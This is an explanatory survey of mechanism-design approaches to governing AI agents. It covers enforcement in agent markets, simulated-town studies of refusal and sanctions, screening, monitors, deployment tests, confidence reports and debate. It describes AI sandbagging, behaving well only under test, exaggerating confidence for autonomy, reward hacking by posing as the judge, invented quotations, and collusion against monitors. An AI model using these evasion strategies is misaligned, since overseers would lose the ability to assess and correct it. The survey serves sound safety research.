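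The design also favoured a regulator by building in observation, commitment, enforcement and responsiveness. All the relevant conduct was public, the regulator never cheated, and fines reduced the profit that the models were told to maximise.

### Public rules and hidden monitoring

*Institutional AI* responds to a broader proposal from Google DeepMind, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). That paper argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of specialised agents that buy and sell each other's services. No single agent would have this general ability, so tests of individual agents would miss it.

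One proposal for markets of AI agents has four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Within the market, a cryptographic identity would link each agent to a legal owner, and a tamper-resistant ledger would record what it did. An agent without assets can't pay a fine, so agents would have to deposit a stake before taking on a high-consequence task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer established malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity surged, and taxes would charge agents for harm they cause others, such as filling a shared database with duplicates.

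Many of these protections prevent harm instead of making agents pay for it. Agents would work in a market with controlled connections to the internet and to real financial systems, and each could use only the tools its registered role requires. Tomašev and colleagues expect a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because an agent is useful only if it can affect the outside world, and any connection that lets it do so could also let it cause harm. They also warn that strict safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents could win customers unless the market rewards certified ones.

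Each layer can catch violations the others miss only if the layers fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss 10% of violations independently will together miss 1%, but they may still miss 10% if both rely on the same model and share its weaknesses.

The two proposals differ most clearly on secrecy. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold the details of monitoring to keep agents from exploiting them, while Pierucci and colleagues would publish the whole graph. Agents must know what is forbidden and what the penalties are to be deterred, but they don't need to know the exact threshold that triggers an investigation. A tax authority, for example, can publish its fines without revealing how it selects returns for audit. But secret criteria make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the enforcer applies them fairly.

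### Refusal and punishment in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared prevention with punishment, then made the enforcer dishonest. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town created by the company Emergence AI, where agents work, talk, vote and can commit crimes. In Emergence AI's test, a town of Grok agents lost all ten inhabitants within four days. The new version also had ten agents, all running the same Grok model. Each took a turn every game hour and could use 39 tools, including four for crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

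The four studies tested CoordX in 79 runs. In CoordX, every action is a digitally signed entry in a record, and software checks each entry against fixed rules before the action takes effect. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol, and all three designed the checking software. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which limits how far their stake in the system could affect the results.

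One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its profile contained instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The studies therefore tested deterrence mainly on one agent that had been told to cause trouble.

#### Refusing crimes in advance

The first study had 21 runs of three game days each. When the software blocked all four crime tools, agents committed no crimes, although they tried 87 times. Signing actions, which created a record but enforced no rule, made no meaningful difference.

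Zero crime follows from the design, because a refused action can't happen, so the side effects are more informative. In some runs the software allowed a fixed number of each crime, and in one the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A designer who relies on prevention has to cover every harmful action, including ones agents have not yet tried. Preventing crime also did not guarantee that a town survived. One strict run ended with only three agents alive because the others had run out of energy.

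#### Punishing crimes afterwards

For the second study, which had 26 runs, the researchers fixed some of the energy problems and made crime more rewarding. Victims and witnesses could report a crime at the police station. In one version, a report had a 30% chance of succeeding for a punch and 21% for a theft, the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes. In the other, the signed record proved every genuine report. The table gives totals for five runs per condition.

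| Condition | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Crimes refused in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sanctions did not reduce crime overall, but few victims walked to the police station to report crimes. In the third study, which had 12 runs, victims could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. With the signed record, 92% of reports were proved, compared with 42% without it. Total crime was 118 with the record and 154 without it.

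Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. Agents that offended again after a sanction took a median of one game hour to do so, which usually meant their next turn. Offenders in this study also made 32 attacks on agents that had reported them. Reporting, like punishing, burdens the agent that does it and benefits the group, so an enforcer that depends on reports still faces the second-order free-rider problem.

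The sanctions were too small to deter even an offender that calculated perfectly, so Anchor's continued offending does not show that it was unresponsive to incentives. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and that a proven report lost it 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain. Victims would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

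Other evidence does suggest that Anchor was unresponsive. Its profile included an instruction to seek conflict, and it treated a report as more conflict in its reasoning. In the second study, making influence worthless did not clearly reduce crime either. Agents with other profiles committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, 11 compared with 28 in the third study. They may have responded to the expected penalty or simply to the statement in the prompt that a reported crime was always proven.

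The market experiment had the opposite result because its fines reduced what the agents were trying to maximise. In the town, changing Anchor's profile would probably have done more than any sanction, but when agents belong to different owners, the others can't make that change.

### The enforcer as a player

In these first three studies, as in the Cournot market, the enforcer was a program that always followed the rules. Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guardians?" In Plato's *Republic*, the idea that a guardian might need a guard is absurd. Juvenal's question suggests an endless chain in which every guard needs another guard, but a society has a limited number of guards.

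An enforcer is a player because it makes choices and has something to gain or lose. It may take a bribe, favour its owner or skip an investigation to save resources. Incentives can keep it honest only if its expected penalty for cheating exceeds its gain. If the enforcer holds the only evidence, the chance of detecting its cheating is close to zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

The fourth CoordX study created this situation. In 20 runs of two game days, the researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which owned Anchor. In the centralised version, Anchor's organisation ran the platform. It refused crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the decentralised version, each organisation ran its own copy of the software. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. A report succeeded only if organisations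 other than the accused agent's could confirm it from the record.

In half the runs, Anchor's organisation cheated by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence and regularly filing false reports against other organisations' agents. The researchers scripted this cheating rather than leaving it to a model.

| Who enforces | Anchor's organisation | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
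|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central host | Honest | 0 | 69 | – |
| Central host | Cheats | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record | Honest | 0 | 88 | – |
| Shared record | Cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. Fifteen of these complaints came from agents in its own organisation, which suffered more than half of Anchor's crimes. Each false report the host upheld led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

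The agents did little to protect themselves. The researchers had expected victims to stop filing useless complaints, but the honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They did not try to retaliate more often than under an honest host, and no agent proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. Two game days may be too short for such responses to develop. Still, designers should not assume that today's agents will notice a corrupt enforcer and organise against it.

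### A central enforcer or a shared record

Hurwicz suggested several ways to end the chain of guardians. Some enforcement is mechanical, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he called "intervenors", are honest by conviction and have enough power to restrain those below them. He also noted that Elinor Ostrom and her co-authors had stressed enforcement by a group's own members over enforcement by an outside authority.

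A shared record combines mechanical and mutual enforcement. Each organisation guards the others, so the chain does not need a final guardian. No organisation decides a case about its own agents. Because software does the checking, second-order free riding is less tempting than when a player has to spend tokens on every punishment.

Relying on intervenors among AI systems would require an AI overseer with good dispositions. Tomašev and colleagues' market would need this to some extent, because simple software can't tell whether a complicated task has been done well. They would leave that decision to AI judges, which they note independent bodies would have to supply and protect from manipulation. An incentive scheme that depends on an AI judge's good character still faces the alignment problem, although it may be easier to secure good character in a few judges than in every agent.

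When the host was honest, the central platform prevented crime just as well as the shared record. It is also simpler, and it avoids the need to give every party a copy of every entry, including any private information an agent puts there. A company that runs all its own agents therefore gains little from a shared record. The case for a shared record is much stronger when agents of rival companies deal with each other on a platform that one of those companies owns.

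Software checks of this kind work only for rules that a program can always decide, such as limits on which tools an agent uses and how often. They don't detect whether a permitted message is misleading. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how much honest agents lose when software restricts them, but they cite a case where the loss was modest. CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted data from redirecting an agent, completed 77% of a set of tasks, compared with 84% without protection.

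Refusal is also difficult when the harm comes from a pattern of actions. Making 60 units of a product is legitimate, and in the Cournot market it becomes harmful only when both firms keep to their own products. A regulator that waits for evidence can distinguish these cases better than a filter on single actions. Not everyone has to trust the regulator. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' regulator applies published rules to public data, so any firm with the manifest and the market data could recalculate whether a fine was justified. This would expose a dishonest regulator, although it would not stop the fine. The check would be impossible if the thresholds were hidden.

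The CoordX experiment was a limited test of mutual enforcement. The agents could not attack the software, and only one organisation cheated, in three specified ways. If two of the three organisations had colluded, they could have confirmed a false report against the third, unless the third could insist on seeing the signed entry. Because every other organisation must accept an action, each also has a veto, which a hostile organisation could use to block its rivals' legitimate work. The researchers did not include that kind of cheating.

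## Screening AI systems whose aims and abilities are unknown

To set a fine, a designer needs some idea of what an agent gains by breaking the rule, and software can refuse a harmful action only if someone has anticipated that action. But the designer may not know a new AI system's aims or abilities. Economists call the usual remedy screening. The designer offers tests or choices that different types of agent respond to differently, and learns the agent's type from its response.

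Bergemann and colleagues adapt the theory of screening to AI agents. An agent's type combines its aims and abilities, and the designer knows only how likely each type is.

### An AI system can hide an ability but not fake one

A more capable AI system can pass for a weaker one, for example by pretending to find no security flaws, but a weaker system can't demonstrate abilities it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on this asymmetry, treating test results as certificates that an agent can withhold but not forge. No such certificate exists for aims, since any system can claim to have good ones.

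Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on purpose after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of an ability. A system can sandbag without planning, though. If developers retrain or discard every version they catch misbehaving, the versions that survive will tend to be those that misbehave only when nobody is watching. In the theory, a "report" is therefore anything a system does before deployment that affects its later treatment, including its test scores, its answers in interviews and its record during a trial period.

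### The revelation principle

A designer could combine tests, interviews, menus of permissions and probation in many ways, but the revelation principle, a standard result in economics, narrows the search. If a scheme has an equilibrium in which each type of agent behaves in a certain way, the designer can get the same behaviour from a direct scheme. In a direct scheme, the agent reports its type, the designer recommends an action, and the agent does best by reporting honestly and following the recommendation.

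The proof lets the designer play the agent's part:

1. Work out what each type would say and do under the original scheme.
2. Ask the agent for its type.
3. Give it the treatment that this type would have obtained, and recommend the action that this type would have taken.

If an agent could gain by lying here, it could also have gained under the original scheme by sending the other type's messages, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. For AI agents, the argument also requires that an agent able to claim a type can send every message that type could send, which one-sided imitation guarantees.

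Rules have to deter a system from combining lying with disobedience, and rules that deter each separately may fail to do this. For example, a system might understate its abilities to avoid close supervision and then take a dangerous action that a weak system could not have taken.

Even with the revelation principle, a designer may have to give something up to get honest reports. A scheme that ignores reports and treats every type of system alike also counts as honest, because no system gains by lying, and in some cases it is the best scheme available.

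### A test that decides an AI system's permissions

Bergemann and colleagues' model of sandbagging could describe a coding agent that decides how large a change to make to a program, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete rewrite. The right size, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere in between. The agent can see θ but the designer can't. The agent's bias *b* is how far beyond θ it would like to go, and its ability *c* is the largest change it can make. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the size of the agent's change and θ.

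The designer's only instrument is a cap *a* on how extensive a change may be. This is an incomplete contract, because the cap can't vary with θ. The agent chooses θ + *b* until it reaches the cap, and then stays at the cap. If the cap lies between *b* and *c*, the designer's average loss is

*L* = *ab*² + (1 − *a*)³/3 − 2*b*³/3.

Raising the cap permits the large changes that are sometimes necessary, but it also gives the agent more room for excess. The best balance is a cap of 1 − *b*, or *c* if the agent can't reach 1 − *b*.

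Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be one of two types. The weaker type has an ability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.1, so its ideal cap is 0.8. The abler type has an ability of 1 and a bias of 0.4, so its ideal cap is 0.6. If a test determines which cap a system gets, the abler type does better by pretending to be the weaker one. The higher cap reduces its average loss, measured from its preferred action, from 0.171 to 0.072.

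A rule that sets caps by test score is incentive compatible only if the cap never falls as measured ability rises. The ideal caps do fall, from 0.8 to 0.6, so the best honest rule is a single cap. It satisfies

(1 − *a*)² = average of *b*² = (0.01 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.085,

which gives a cap of about 0.71. The table shows the designer's losses.

| Rule | Weaker system | Abler system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
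| Ideal caps, with types known | 0.010 | 0.075 | 0.042 |
| One cap of 0.71 | 0.015 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Ideal caps offered, and the abler system sandbags | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| No cap | 0.010 | 0.117 | 0.064 |

The common cap achieves about four fifths of the improvement that full knowledge would bring, so most of the benefit comes from setting any sensible limit. Sandbagging adds little to the average loss, but when the abler system sandbags, the designer loses more than the 0.083 they would lose by ignoring the system and always making a change of 1/2.

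A reward for honesty would solve the problem if the designer could offer one. The more capable system gains just under 0.1 by sandbagging, so a bonus worth 0.1 to it would be enough to make it reveal its ability. The weaker system couldn't claim the bonus, because it can't pass the test. This follows from Bergemann and colleagues' general theorem, under which rewards can make agents honest unless there is a cycle of types, each able to pass for the next, whose gains from doing so add up to more than zero. No such cycle exists when only the more capable system can imitate the other. The example therefore applies to a designer who has nothing to offer except permissions.

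### When testing helps

The value of a test of ability depends on how aims vary with ability, which the test does not measure. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if more capable systems are less biased, the designer does as well as if it knew every system's type. If the biases in the example are swapped, so that the weaker system's bias is 0.4 and the more capable system's is 0.1, the ideal caps become 0.6 and 0.9. The weaker system prefers the looser cap but can't pass the test for it. The average loss with these caps is 0.042, compared with 0.047 under the best common cap.

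If more capable systems are more biased, testing does not improve on the best single cap for all systems. If bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best rule sets one cap for a range of systems in the middle and a looser one for the most capable, which can prove that they belong to the well-behaved group.

Leading AI companies' safety policies require stricter safeguards for more capable models. A model that would rather avoid those safeguards has the same reason to sandbag as it would under a cap that falls with ability. Developers can reduce this problem by making abilities harder to hide. Bergemann and colleagues mention a technique that exposes hidden abilities by adding a little noise to the model.

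Developers can also try to learn more about a system's aims. Suppose that every system can take any action, so that a test of ability reveals nothing. If no system's bias exceeds the cap, the best cap is then

*a* = 1 − √(*m*² + *v*),

where *m* is the average bias and *v* its variance. In the example, *m* is 0.25 and *v* is 0.0225, which again gives a cap of 0.71. If the designer knew that the bias was exactly 0.25, it would set the cap at 0.75 and lose 0.042 on average. Uncertainty about the bias thus costs about 0.005 under the best cap, compared with 0.0225 without a cap. Bergemann and colleagues also show that reducing the average bias and reducing the uncertainty each make the other more valuable. A better-aligned system gets more freedom, and the designer then has more to lose by misjudging it.

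### Agents that report on each other

A designer who can't verify an agent's report can sometimes compare it with another agent's. Suppose two agents inspect a software update that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Exactly one of them finds a flaw if the update is unsafe, and neither does if it is safe. Each agent decides whether to install the update on half of a company's machines, and always prefers to install it. The company wants both agents to install the update if it is safe and neither to install it if it is unsafe.

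An agent that finds a flaw knows that the other agent has found none. An agent that finds nothing assigns a probability of 2/3 to the other also having found nothing. The designer can therefore treat each report as a forecast of the other agent's report. The score is twice the forecast probability of the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squared forecast probabilities.

| | Other reports no flaw | Other reports a flaw |
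|---|---|---|
| Agent reports no flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports a flaw | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that has found a flaw scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. An agent that has found nothing scores 5/9 on average by admitting this and 1/3 by inventing a flaw. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases, and the designer can multiply the scores until this advantage outweighs anything an agent might gain by lying. Another part of the reward cancels the agents' preference for installing and forbids every action except the recommended one.

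Bergemann and colleagues prove that peer scoring of this kind can implement any plan the agents are able to carry out, if different types hold different beliefs about the other agents. They present the result as a benchmark. It requires the designer to know what each type believes and to have unlimited rewards and penalties. Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If one agent always reports a flaw and the other never does, neither gains by changing its report, and nobody installs anything. A side deal would also defeat the scheme, since two agents that could commit to never reporting a flaw would each score 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 under honesty.

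Related methods have had some success with language models. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu, Carroll and Allen scored each model's answers by how well a separate model could use them to predict other models' answers. Training on pairs of answers ranked by these scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when it was trained to deceive.

### Rewards that depend on another agent's action

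Coupled rewards make two biased agents correct each other without any reports. Suppose both agents can see the right action, but one prefers an action 0.4 above it and the other prefers one 0.4 below it. The designer knows the biases are opposite, but not their size or which agent has which. The designer penalizes each agent by *k* times the square of the gap between their actions.

Each agent now moves towards the other, and in equilibrium each misses the right action by its bias divided by 1 + 2*k*. With *k* = 4.5, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.04. The designer can bring the error as close to zero as they like by raising *k*. Bergemann and colleagues give a formula for rewards that work whenever the designer knows how the two biases are related and one bias rises as the other falls.

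The method depends on knowing the agents' biases accurately. If the biases are actually 0.4 and −0.2, the same penalty leaves the agents 0.13 and 0.07 too high. If both are 0.4, the agents already agree, so the penalty has no effect. Two copies of one model are likely to share a bias, which makes them poor candidates for this scheme.

### A weak monitor for a strong agent

A designer may not understand a strong agent well enough to set its rewards, but may have a weaker AI system that can detect the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues study such a monitor, which knows the agent's bias but not the right action and has a bias of its own. They compare letting the monitor approve or reject the use of the agent, choose which actions the agent may take, or set the agent's rewards.

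A monitor with more power can use its knowledge more precisely, but it can also impose its own bias. If the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the strong agent has either a bias of 0.3 or none, the best choice depends on the probability that the agent is biased. Below about 9%, the designer does best to let the monitor only approve or reject. Between about 9% and 12%, the monitor should choose the permitted actions, and above about 12%, it should set rewards. Deciding whether to give an AI overseer more authority therefore requires comparing its faults with those of the system it oversees.

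The designer can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules. Each schedule exactly cancels one possible bias, so the monitor reports the agent's bias by picking a schedule. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 that faces an agent with a bias of 0.3 would like to report 0.2, because the agent would then go 0.1 too far, as the monitor wants. To prevent this, each schedule also rewards two actions far outside the normal scale of 0 to 1, such as −0.8 and 1.8. The agent never takes these actions if the monitor reports truthfully but sometimes does if the monitor lies. In this example, if the monitor reported 0.2, the agent would choose 1.8 whenever the right action was above 0.9. The monitor's average loss would then be 0.056, compared with 0.01 for telling the truth, so it does best to tell the truth. The designer gets exactly the right action every time and only has to know a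 limit on the monitor's bias.

This scheme works only if the monitor makes no mistakes. If the monitor misjudged the agent's bias by 0.1, the agent would take the extreme action in a tenth of cases, and the designer would lose about 0.081 on average. That is almost as much as the designer would lose by ignoring the agent and always choosing 1/2. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the monitor sees the bias perfectly, which no current method of reading a model's reasoning can guarantee.

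### Commitment and changing rules

Several of these schemes use unbounded rewards or penalties. That is realistic for reward scores in training but not for fines in deployment, so peer scoring and coupled rewards are easier to apply in training. Permission caps are less demanding, because software can enforce them whatever the system's aims.

The results also assume that the designer keeps its word and that the situation arises only once. In the permissions example, a designer that learned it had the abler system would want to lower the cap from 0.71 to 0.6. A system that expected this would hide its ability, even though the announced rule gave it no reason to. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and that a designer might revise the rules after seeing what agents do.

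The economist Lynne Kiesling, in a 2026 commentary on her site Knowledge Problem, regards this as the main gap in the theory. She contrasts it with electricity markets in which thermostats and water heaters bid for power every few minutes. When demand is too high, the price rises and demand falls, so the market keeps correcting itself. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, those paying the changing price saved 27% on their bills, and peak demand fell by 15% to 17%. She argues that testing an AI system once before deployment provides no such feedback, and that the theory doesn't specify who may change the rules when conditions change.

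Her water heater example supports the case for feedback, but a strategic AI system, unlike a water heater, might conceal its abilities to get better terms later. For such a system, feedback conflicts with commitment. A designer who can revise the rules can correct mistakes, but the system then has a reason to influence the revisions. A possible compromise is to commit in advance to how the rules may change, for example by promising that a revealed ability will never lead to a tighter cap.

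### Tests that an AI system can't tell from the real task

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model a designer who can only test a system and then decide whether to deploy it. The designer can't restrict what the deployed system does, or reward or punish it. If a misaligned system can recognise a test, it behaves well until deployment and badly afterwards, so the test is worthless.

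The designer has an advantage because it can erase an AI system's memory or run many copies of it. Suppose that the tests look exactly like the real task and that the system remembers none of them. The system must then use the same strategy in both, though that strategy may be random. The designer runs *N* tests and deploys the system only if it behaves well in all of them. A misaligned system gets *R* if it misbehaves in deployment, −1 if it behaves well there and 0 if it is never deployed.

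If the system behaves well with probability *p* each time, it expects

*p*ᴺ × [(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*].

Always misbehaving gets it nothing, because it never passes. Always behaving well gets it −1. Its best choice is

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

With *R* = 1, a misaligned system passes a single test 25% of the time, three tests about 5% of the time and ten tests about 0.04% of the time. An aligned system always passes, so with enough tests the designer can screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly.

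A designer may even gain by deploying a system it knows to be misaligned. If *R* = 4, the system would accept behaving well up to 80% of the time in exchange for the chance to misbehave the rest of the time. The designer can demand good behaviour in slightly less than 80% of a large number of tests, and the system will then behave well about that often in deployment too. If good behaviour is worth 1 to the designer and bad behaviour is worth −1, the designer gains about 0.6 on average.

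Only this second use of testing depends on commitment. Without commitment, a designer who expected to gain by deploying a misaligned system would deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the system would have no reason to behave well. Screening still works without commitment, because a designer who sees a perfect record over many tests has good reason to deploy the system anyway.

Chen and colleagues prove that screening works in the long run even if the tests imitate deployment imperfectly, as long as every clue the system might see in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. For example, a system that misbehaves whenever it sees a clue that occurs in 1% of tests has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, but only a 0.7% chance of passing 500. A clue that never appears in tests would defeat the scheme. This limitation is serious because frontier models already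 distinguish tests from deployment well above chance, as Bergemann and colleagues report.

If the designer can't erase the system's memory, the designer can keep the number of tests secret and random. This works as well as erasing memory if the designer can commit to a testing plan in advance, but otherwise it doesn't work at all. To keep the system uncertain whether it is being tested, the designer must sometimes deploy it before the tests have revealed anything, and a designer free to change the plan would run another test instead.

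These results cover a deliberately pessimistic case, in which a misaligned system would rather stay out of use than always behave well. If it has the opposite preference, the designer can get it to behave well every time. In both cases, the system must care about its prospects and calculate them sensibly. A system that misbehaves by mistake or out of habit would still fail many tests, but these formulas would not predict how many.

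### Limiting an AI system without learning its aims

A designer can also limit the damage a system could do without finding out its aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that handing over every decision to an AI system makes sense only if its values are almost identical to one's own. Handing over particular kinds of decision can make sense even if its values are moderately misaligned, provided the system is much better informed or can do more.

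Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, work out what limits to set on an AI system that is either fully aligned or fully hostile. The system decides which patients get a treatment that helps some and harms others. Each patient the treatment helps counts as 1, each it harms as −1, and each untreated patient as 0. The designer fixes how many patients the system treats and how much its data can reveal about who will benefit, weighing the best possible result against the worst.

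In the paper's example, the treatment would help 4 in 9 patients, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. Out of 900 patients, 400 would benefit. If the system has perfect information and must treat 400 patients, an aligned one helps all 400 and a hostile one harms 400. The weighted result is −100, so the designer would do better to treat nobody.

The designer does better by lowering the number of treatments to 150 and using data that reveals some patients who are certain to benefit but no group in which fewer than a third would benefit. An aligned system then helps 150 people. The worst a hostile system can do is treat a group in which 50 benefit and 100 suffer, a net result of −50. The weighted result is now 25, so the system is worth using.

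The best restrictions are always lopsided in this way. Where a treatment usually fails, the designer should allow any information about who will benefit and limit information about who will be harmed. Where it usually works, the designer should do the reverse. The designer should rely on the system first where the usual success rate is close to one half, because the human is most uncertain about the outcome there. As the designer worries more that the system is hostile, the designer withdraws it first from a group with a 10% success rate, then from one with a 70% rate, and last from one with a 44% rate.

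Fudenberg and Liang's approach avoids the hardest assumptions of screening because it does not rely on the system reporting honestly or responding to incentives. The designer must still control the system's data and enforce the treatment rate, and must commit to the data and the rate before the system acts. The designer must also know how much unfamiliar data could reveal, which is hard to judge for medical images or free text. The first version of the paper, *Friend or Foe* (2025), lists partial alignment and repeated dealings with the same system as open problems.

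### Confidence reports and the credibility trilemma

A designer could let an agent act alone whenever it reports enough confidence and send other cases to a person, instead of setting limits in advance. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows how this gives the agent an incentive to exaggerate. The agent reports a probability of success *r* when the true probability is *p*. Training penalises inaccuracy by *w* × (*r* − *p*)², and the agent gains *B* if it gets permission to act.

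Suppose that the designer approves any report of at least 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7. Raising the report to 0.9 reduces the agent's expected accuracy reward by *w* × 0.04, so the agent exaggerates if *B* is more than 4% of *w*. No ordinary reward for accuracy prevents such exaggeration as long as approval also depends on the report. Exaggeration is also slow to detect, because the designer needs many cases to estimate a success rate. According to one of the paper's formulas, about 600 observations are enough to detect an overstatement of ten percentage points with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

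The trilemma arises when some of the most useful actions fall below the approval threshold. An agent then can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without asking. It has to ask for permission, exaggerate its confidence, or choose a safer and less useful action. This result is almost true by definition, since an honest report below the threshold does not get approval. The more informative finding is how strong an incentive the rules give an agent to exaggerate.

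The trilemma doesn't contradict the revelation principle, which applies when the designer can choose any rewards. Lovén and colleagues allow the designer only a standard accuracy score and an approval rule. The designer can still often make the right decisions by raising the approval threshold to offset exaggeration. Suppose it wants to approve actions with a true probability of at least 0.8, and *B* is 1% of *w*. An agent is then willing to exaggerate by up to 0.1, so the designer should set the threshold at 0.9. Agents with a true probability between 0.8 and 0.9 will falsely report 0.9 and be correctly approved, while those below 0.8 would lose more from the accuracy score than they would gain from approval. If *B* is more than 4% of *w*, however, some agents below 0.8 will get approval even with a threshold of 1.

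In an experiment with 540 configurations, the researchers generated several answers to each task and kept the one with the highest reward. The results supported all five hypotheses, and repeating the experiment with two more families of open models gave consistent results. Selecting answers by reward can inflate confidence even if no model intends to deceive, so the results are evidence about what such rewards favour, not about strategic lying.

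Lovén and colleagues suggest two remedies, both of which give up full autonomy. An enforced commitment can require the agent to hand difficult cases to a trusted person or system. Alternatively, a separate critic that is rewarded only for accuracy can report the confidence. The critic has no reason to exaggerate, but it must know as much about the agent's chances as the agent does. Small errors in its estimates barely affect its accuracy score, but they let through unsafe actions near the threshold in proportion to the size of the errors.

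## Setting AI systems against each other, and the problem of collusion

Peer scoring, coupled rewards and separate critics all use one AI system to correct another. The idea is that rivalry can protect people from systems they can't judge for themselves. Neither system has to be trustworthy, as long as each gains by exposing the other. These schemes depend above all on the systems acting independently, because collusion would defeat them.

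### Debate before a judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a judge and each earns a reward only by winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system's gain is the other's loss. Debate depends on true answers surviving the best available attack more often than false ones. If the judge accepts 80% of true answers after hearing the critic and 30% of false ones, a system that can find the truth raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points by telling it. If critics can discredit true answers as easily as false ones, telling the truth gives the system no advantage.

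Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the training reward. It tends to go wrong when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model wrote a solution as the solver and argued that the solution was wrong as the critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

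Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap. Sustaining accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

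The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words corrected this imbalance but prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the judge could not reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

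Opposed rewards overrode instructions. Solvers prompted to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems anyway, and critics prompted to confirm correct solutions learned to quibble with them. But a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, improved slowly. The premise of debate therefore held only in part, even in mathematics, where the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, spurious criticism made reward hacking worse. Nobody has yet shown that debate training works for questions of judgement or value, where persuasive falsehoods are probably harder to detect.

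### Competition between misaligned systems

Debate needs two players with exactly opposed rewards. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask what a user can expect from a market of AI systems with different payoffs. Their condition is that some weighted combination of the systems' payoffs, with no negative weights, comes within a small error ε of the user's payoff, apart from a constant. No single system's payoff has to be close to the user's, and the user does not need to know the weights.

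Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose half the patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 1 to everybody and the wrong one 0. Company A's system also gains 0.6 when the doctor prescribes drug A and loses 0.6 when the doctor prescribes drug B. Company B's system has the opposite bias. The biases cancel, so the average of the two systems' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff.

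If company A's system has no competitor, it does best by recommending drug A every time. It then gets 1.1 on average, compared with 1 for honest advice, and half the patients get the wrong drug. Now suppose the doctor tries both companies' systems and keeps the one that gives better results. Company B's system gets −0.1 while the doctor follows its rival, but it could win the doctor over with honest advice and get 1, so the biased advice is no longer an equilibrium.

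The general proof takes three steps:

1. The user would choose any system that switched to perfectly helpful advice. In equilibrium no system gains by switching, so each already gets at least as much as it would from giving that advice.
2. The same is then true of the weighted sum of their payoffs.
3. That sum matches the user's payoff to within ε in both situations, so the user loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned system.

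Collina and colleagues also prove versions for a user who consults every system before deciding. These need further assumptions about what the user could learn from a perfectly aligned system.

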